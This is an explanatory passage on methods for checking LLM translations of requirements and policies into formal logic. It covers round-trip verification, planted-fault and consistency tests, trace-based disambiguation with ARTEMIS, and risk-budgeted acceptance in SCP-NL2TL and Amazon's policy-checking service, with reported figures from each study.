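Using fixed rules to turn formulas into English avoids the paraphraser's errors, provided the rules are right. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a service from Amazon Web Services that turns company policies into logical rules. To show these rules to non-experts in English, the service uses templates such as "if … then …" rather than a language model, which might invent something. The resulting text is exact but hard to follow when the formula is long. The indented text in the capture-the-flag study was also a direct rendering of the formulas,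 and it did not make people more accurate.

### Round trips

A round-trip check replaces the human comparison with an automated one. A model translates the sentence into a formula, paraphrases the formula, and translates the paraphrase into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

Karia and colleagues used an early version of the roundtrip check in ∀uto∃val (2024). *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) explains that ∀uto∃val starts from a formula that a program generates. A model translates it into English and back into logic, and the test compares the result with the starting formula. This measures how well a model translates in general, but not whether the formula for a particular human-written requirement is right.

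Amrollahi and colleagues start from the human-written sentence instead. They tested 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using a logic without temporal operators. If the two formulas differed, they used a model to diagnose which of the three translations was wrong and rewrite it, for up to three rounds. The table shows how many rules ended with two equivalent formulas.

| Rules | Translator | No repair | Repair, translator diagnoses | Repair, Claude diagnoses |
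|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% | same |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% | 91% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% | same |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 79% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at identifying which translation was at fault. It identified the first translation as faulty in 83% of repair rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, mainly because the prompt told it to examine the translations in order and stop at the first fault. In a rerun of the first round with a prompt that asked it to consider all three together, the shares fell to 9% and 16%.

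When the model repairs a mismatch by rewriting the paraphrase or the second formula, the rule can pass even though the first formula hasn't changed, so a higher pass rate after repair doesn't mean the first formulas are more accurate. Passing is the right outcome if the first formula was correct and a bad paraphrase caused the mismatch. If the first formula was wrong, the repair removes the warning but leaves the error in place.

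A stable round trip cannot prove that a formula is faithful, because the solver compares two formulas and never uses the original sentence. Take the requirement "Whenever the pressure is high or the tank is overheating, the valve shall be open at the next step":

1. The model drops a condition and writes G(`pressure_high` → X `valve_open`).
2. It correctly paraphrases this as "Whenever the pressure is high, the valve is open at the next step."
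3. It correctly translates the paraphrase into G(`pressure_high` → X `valve_open`).

The formulas are identical, so the check passes even though both omit overheating. If the second and third translations were always perfect, every formula would pass, whether or not it matched the original sentence.

Passing is still some evidence of a correct translation, probably because a sentence that confuses a model once tends to confuse it again. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small, separate language model to compare each original rule with its paraphrase. It classified the two as contradictory or unrelated for 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. The model is unreliable on legal text, so these aren't error rates, but the difference suggests that a failed round trip is a useful warning. Many of the rules that still failed after every kind of repair had exceptions, nested conditions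 or thresholds that depend on another quantity. The paraphrase sometimes turned an exception into a positive statement, so the second formula meant the opposite of the first.

Hall and Eiers used VERIMED, their system for auditing requirements, to run round trips on medical device requirements with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 64 dialysis requirements came back as equivalent formulas. For an infusion pump that patients use to give themselves painkillers, 135 of 144 requirements (94%) did so at first, and the other nine did after one repair. The mismatches included dropped "else" branches and mixed-up alarm settings.

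Hall and Eiers acknowledge that their formulas lose some meaning despite the perfect scores. The formulas describe single states, so a requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped" becomes a statement about the current moment. Neither formula in the round trip can express "remains", so comparing them cannot detect the loss. A stable round trip also doesn't show that a sentence has only one meaning, because the trip can start from any admissible reading and return to that same reading.

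Both papers advise against using the formulas in safety-critical systems without independent expert review. The round trip can help reviewers decide which formulas to check first, but a person still needs to check the ones that pass.

### Planted faults and consistency checks

One way to test a check is to plant known errors and count how many it finds. Hall and Eiers did this twice for the dialysis machine. They first created 256 faults in four categories taken from incident reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. They then hand-wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements and had the model translate it.

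| Type of fault | Detected, first test | Detected, hand-written faults |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm behaviour | 64 of 64 | 2 of 2 |
| Change of operating mode | 63 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong value | 62 of 64 | 3 of 4 |
| Limit violation | 60 of 64 | 34 of 34 |
| Total | 249 of 256 (97.3%) | 63 of 64 (98.4%) |

A fault counted as detected if a solver could distinguish the faulty formula from the original. An engineer with a newly translated requirement has no correct formula to compare it with. The rates therefore show that the formulas are precise enough to express such faults, and that the translator responds to changes in the wording. They do not mean that VERIMED would find 97% of the errors in a new translation.

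A *consistency check* tests whether all the formulas can be true together, and it can be run without the original formula. In the same experiment, it found none of the hand-written faults, because all 64 sets containing one were consistent. One original requirement was to disconnect the patient's filter and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C. The faulty version required the opposite and was still consistent with the other 63 requirements.

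A consistency check can never expose an error that only makes a requirement weaker. If the correct requirements are consistent, at least one trace satisfies all of them. Weakening a formula only adds to the traces it allows, so that trace still satisfies the weakened set. The check can find some formulas that are too strong, and it is valuable for assumptions, where a contradiction would make every proof succeed. LTLGuard and Amazon's service both look for conflicts of this kind. But a set that passes may contain any number of wrong formulas, so consistency shouldn't count towards an accuracy score.

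People also use "consistency" for agreement between repeated translations of one sentence. Checking for this agreement finds errors, mainly those that vary from run to run. In the *SCP-NL2TL* test, GPT-5.2 translated each sentence into signal temporal logic five times. When the attempts disagreed, 78% of the translations were wrong, but 37.5% were wrong even when the attempts agreed, because a model can repeat the same misreading.

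### Judging example behaviours

An engineer can look at a trace and decide whether the system may behave that way, without reading a formula or a paraphrase. ARTEMIS, built by Mendoza and colleagues, uses these decisions to choose between candidate formulas. It looks for a trace that one candidate allows and another forbids. The engineer accepts or rejects the trace, and ARTEMIS discards every candidate that conflicts with that decision.

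Suppose the candidates for the valve requirement are outputs A and B from the earlier comparison. Output A, ¬F(p ∧ ¬X v), is equivalent to the reference formula, and output B, G(p → F v), replaces the deadline with "eventually". This trace separates them:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | high | normal | normal |
| Valve | shut | shut | open |

Output A forbids the trace because the valve is still shut at step 2. Output B allows it because the valve opens at step 3. The engineer only has to decide whether opening at step 3 is soon enough. The requirement is worded "at the next step", so the answer is no, and ARTEMIS discards output B.

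The procedure depends on at least one candidate being correct. Suppose the only candidates are output B and output E, which is p → X v and lacks "always". On the trace above, output E forbids the late opening and output B allows it, so a correct answer leaves output E. If ARTEMIS instead shows a trace where the pressure first rises at step 2 and the valve never opens, output B forbids it and output E allows it, so a correct answer leaves output B. In both cases, the engineer ends up with a formula that is too weak.

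ARTEMIS reduces the work in two ways. First, it splits the sentence into phrases, and the engineer confirms that nothing is missing or invented. It can then show traces for one phrase at a time, so each trace has few variables. Second, it chooses traces that divide the remaining candidates roughly in half. In an autopilot example, three answers were enough to choose among nine possible translations of one phrase. LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares candidates two at a time, could need eight.

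Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on five datasets containing 218 requirements in total. The last two columns show ARTEMIS's accuracy divided by that of the best competing method.

| Dataset | Requirements | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilator | 121 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Robots in the nuclear industry | 46 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| Thales indoor positioning system | 22 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
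| Lockheed Martin aircraft systems | 15 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| DeepSTL (driving, robotics and electronics) | 14 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| All | 218 | 1.57 | 1.43 |

The reported 1.57-fold gain in accuracy comes from writing restricted English first and is the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models date from 2025. The gain was measured on the candidates before any engineer had judged a trace. A requirement counted as solved if at least one of ten candidates was equivalent to a reading the experts considered plausible, and some ventilator requirements had as many as 64 plausible readings. The share of correct first attempts could be much lower.

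ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces than LTLTalk on average, 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates, and 10.83 times fewer in the most extreme case. The difference matters in practice, because the most traces any requirement needed was 11 with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk.

In this comparison, a program judged the traces instead of a person. It answered according to an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. One wrong answer can permanently discard the correct formula. If an engineer judges each trace correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting 11 in a row right is 57%. Judging a trace against an English sentence is probably easier than judging it against a formula, but the study doesn't measure how often people get it right.

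Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so a good one was always available. Without the experts' formulas, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to produce any plausible formula for 31 of the 218 requirements (14%), even with up to 1,000 attempts at each. For those requirements, an engineer could answer every question correctly and still get a wrong formula.

### Leaving sentences unanswered

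A translator can also withhold formulas that are likely to be wrong and leave the original sentences to an engineer. *SCP-NL2TL* adds this step to any translator. It gives each formula a suspicion score by averaging the mismatch found by back-translation and the disagreement between five repeated translations. For signal temporal logic, this score ranked a wrong translation as more suspicious than a right one 71% of the time, compared with 63% for back-translation alone and 66% for disagreement alone. Averaging three kinds of rating from the same judge model, without the repeated translations, reached only 66%, presumably because the ratings shared many errors.

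The system accepts a formula if its score is no higher than a threshold τ. To set the threshold, the researchers used n sentences with known reference formulas. If W(τ) is the number of wrong translations among them that the threshold would accept, they chose the highest τ for which

(W(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the risk budget. With 600 sentences and α = 10%, at most 59 wrong translations may pass the threshold. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, the share of all new sentences whose formula is both accepted and wrong will then be at most α.

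This is weaker than a guarantee that 90% of accepted formulas are right, because the 10% error budget is a share of all sentences, including the unanswered ones. For signal temporal logic, GPT-5.2 got about 47% of translations wrong, and the system accepted 34.7% of all translations at that budget. If it used the whole budget, 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong (10 of every 34.7). Within the same budget, the system could have accepted about 21% of formulas by choosing at random, or 63% with a score that perfectly separated right formulas from wrong ones.

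The system accepted no LTL formulas at the same budget, because GPT-5.2 made too many errors that looked no more suspicious than correct translations. It accepted 88.9% of formulas in a logic for spatial relations, where the translator was a version of Llama 3 trained for the task and was wrong only about 15% of the time.

The guarantee also assumes that new sentences resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When the researchers set the threshold using sentences of one level of complexity and tested it on sentences of another, accepted errors exceeded the 10% budget in four of six cases and reached 15.1%. A filter for unusual sentences brought three of the four back below 10%. The researchers counted a translation as wrong when it differed from the reference formula, so any mistakes in the references also affect the guarantee.

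Amazon's service reports a figure that looks much stronger, a *soundness* above 99%. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of the paper in November 2025. The service translates a policy document into logical rules, then checks whether a chatbot's answer follows from them. An and colleagues define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The service checked 563 questions with answers three times each, making 1,689 decisions. It approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. Its soundness was therefore 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%, but only 94.4% of the answers it approved were right. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers (14.9%).

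The service left 1,510 answers (89%) without approval. It judged some of these invalid and couldn't reach a conclusion on others, but the soundness figure doesn't distinguish between them. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67%, because two-thirds of the answers in this test were valid. Amazon uses this measure because its customers want to know how often any given request leads to a wrong approval, and they can send unapproved answers back to the chatbot or to a person.

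Much of the caution comes from having three language models translate each answer and approving it only if all three agree. Compared with a single translation, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. The share of approvals that were correct rose only from 92.2% to 94.4%.

Amazon's soundness figure and the risk budget in *SCP-NL2TL* have the same denominator, so their results can be compared side by side. The table shows the *SCP-NL2TL* results for a system that uses its entire risk budget.

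| System and task | Accepted | Accepted and wrong, share of all inputs | Wrong, share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, signal temporal logic | 34.7% | 10% | 29% |
| Wang and colleagues, spatial logic | 88.9% | 10% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues, LTL | 0% | 0% | – |
| An and colleagues, answers about policies | 10.6% | 0.6% | 5.6% |

At the first row's rates, an engineer with 100 requirements to translate into signal temporal logic would receive 35 formulas with around ten errors among them, and would have to translate the other 65 or so by hand. The 99.4% in the last row applies to the service's judgments of answers, so it does not mean that 99.4% of the policy rules were translated correctly.

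No one corrected the translator's rules in that test. In a separate case study of an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. Wrong approvals then fell from two to none in 62 test cases, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 of the 44 valid answers. Only about a third of the cases were new to the people making the corrections, so the improvement on unfamiliar questions may be smaller.
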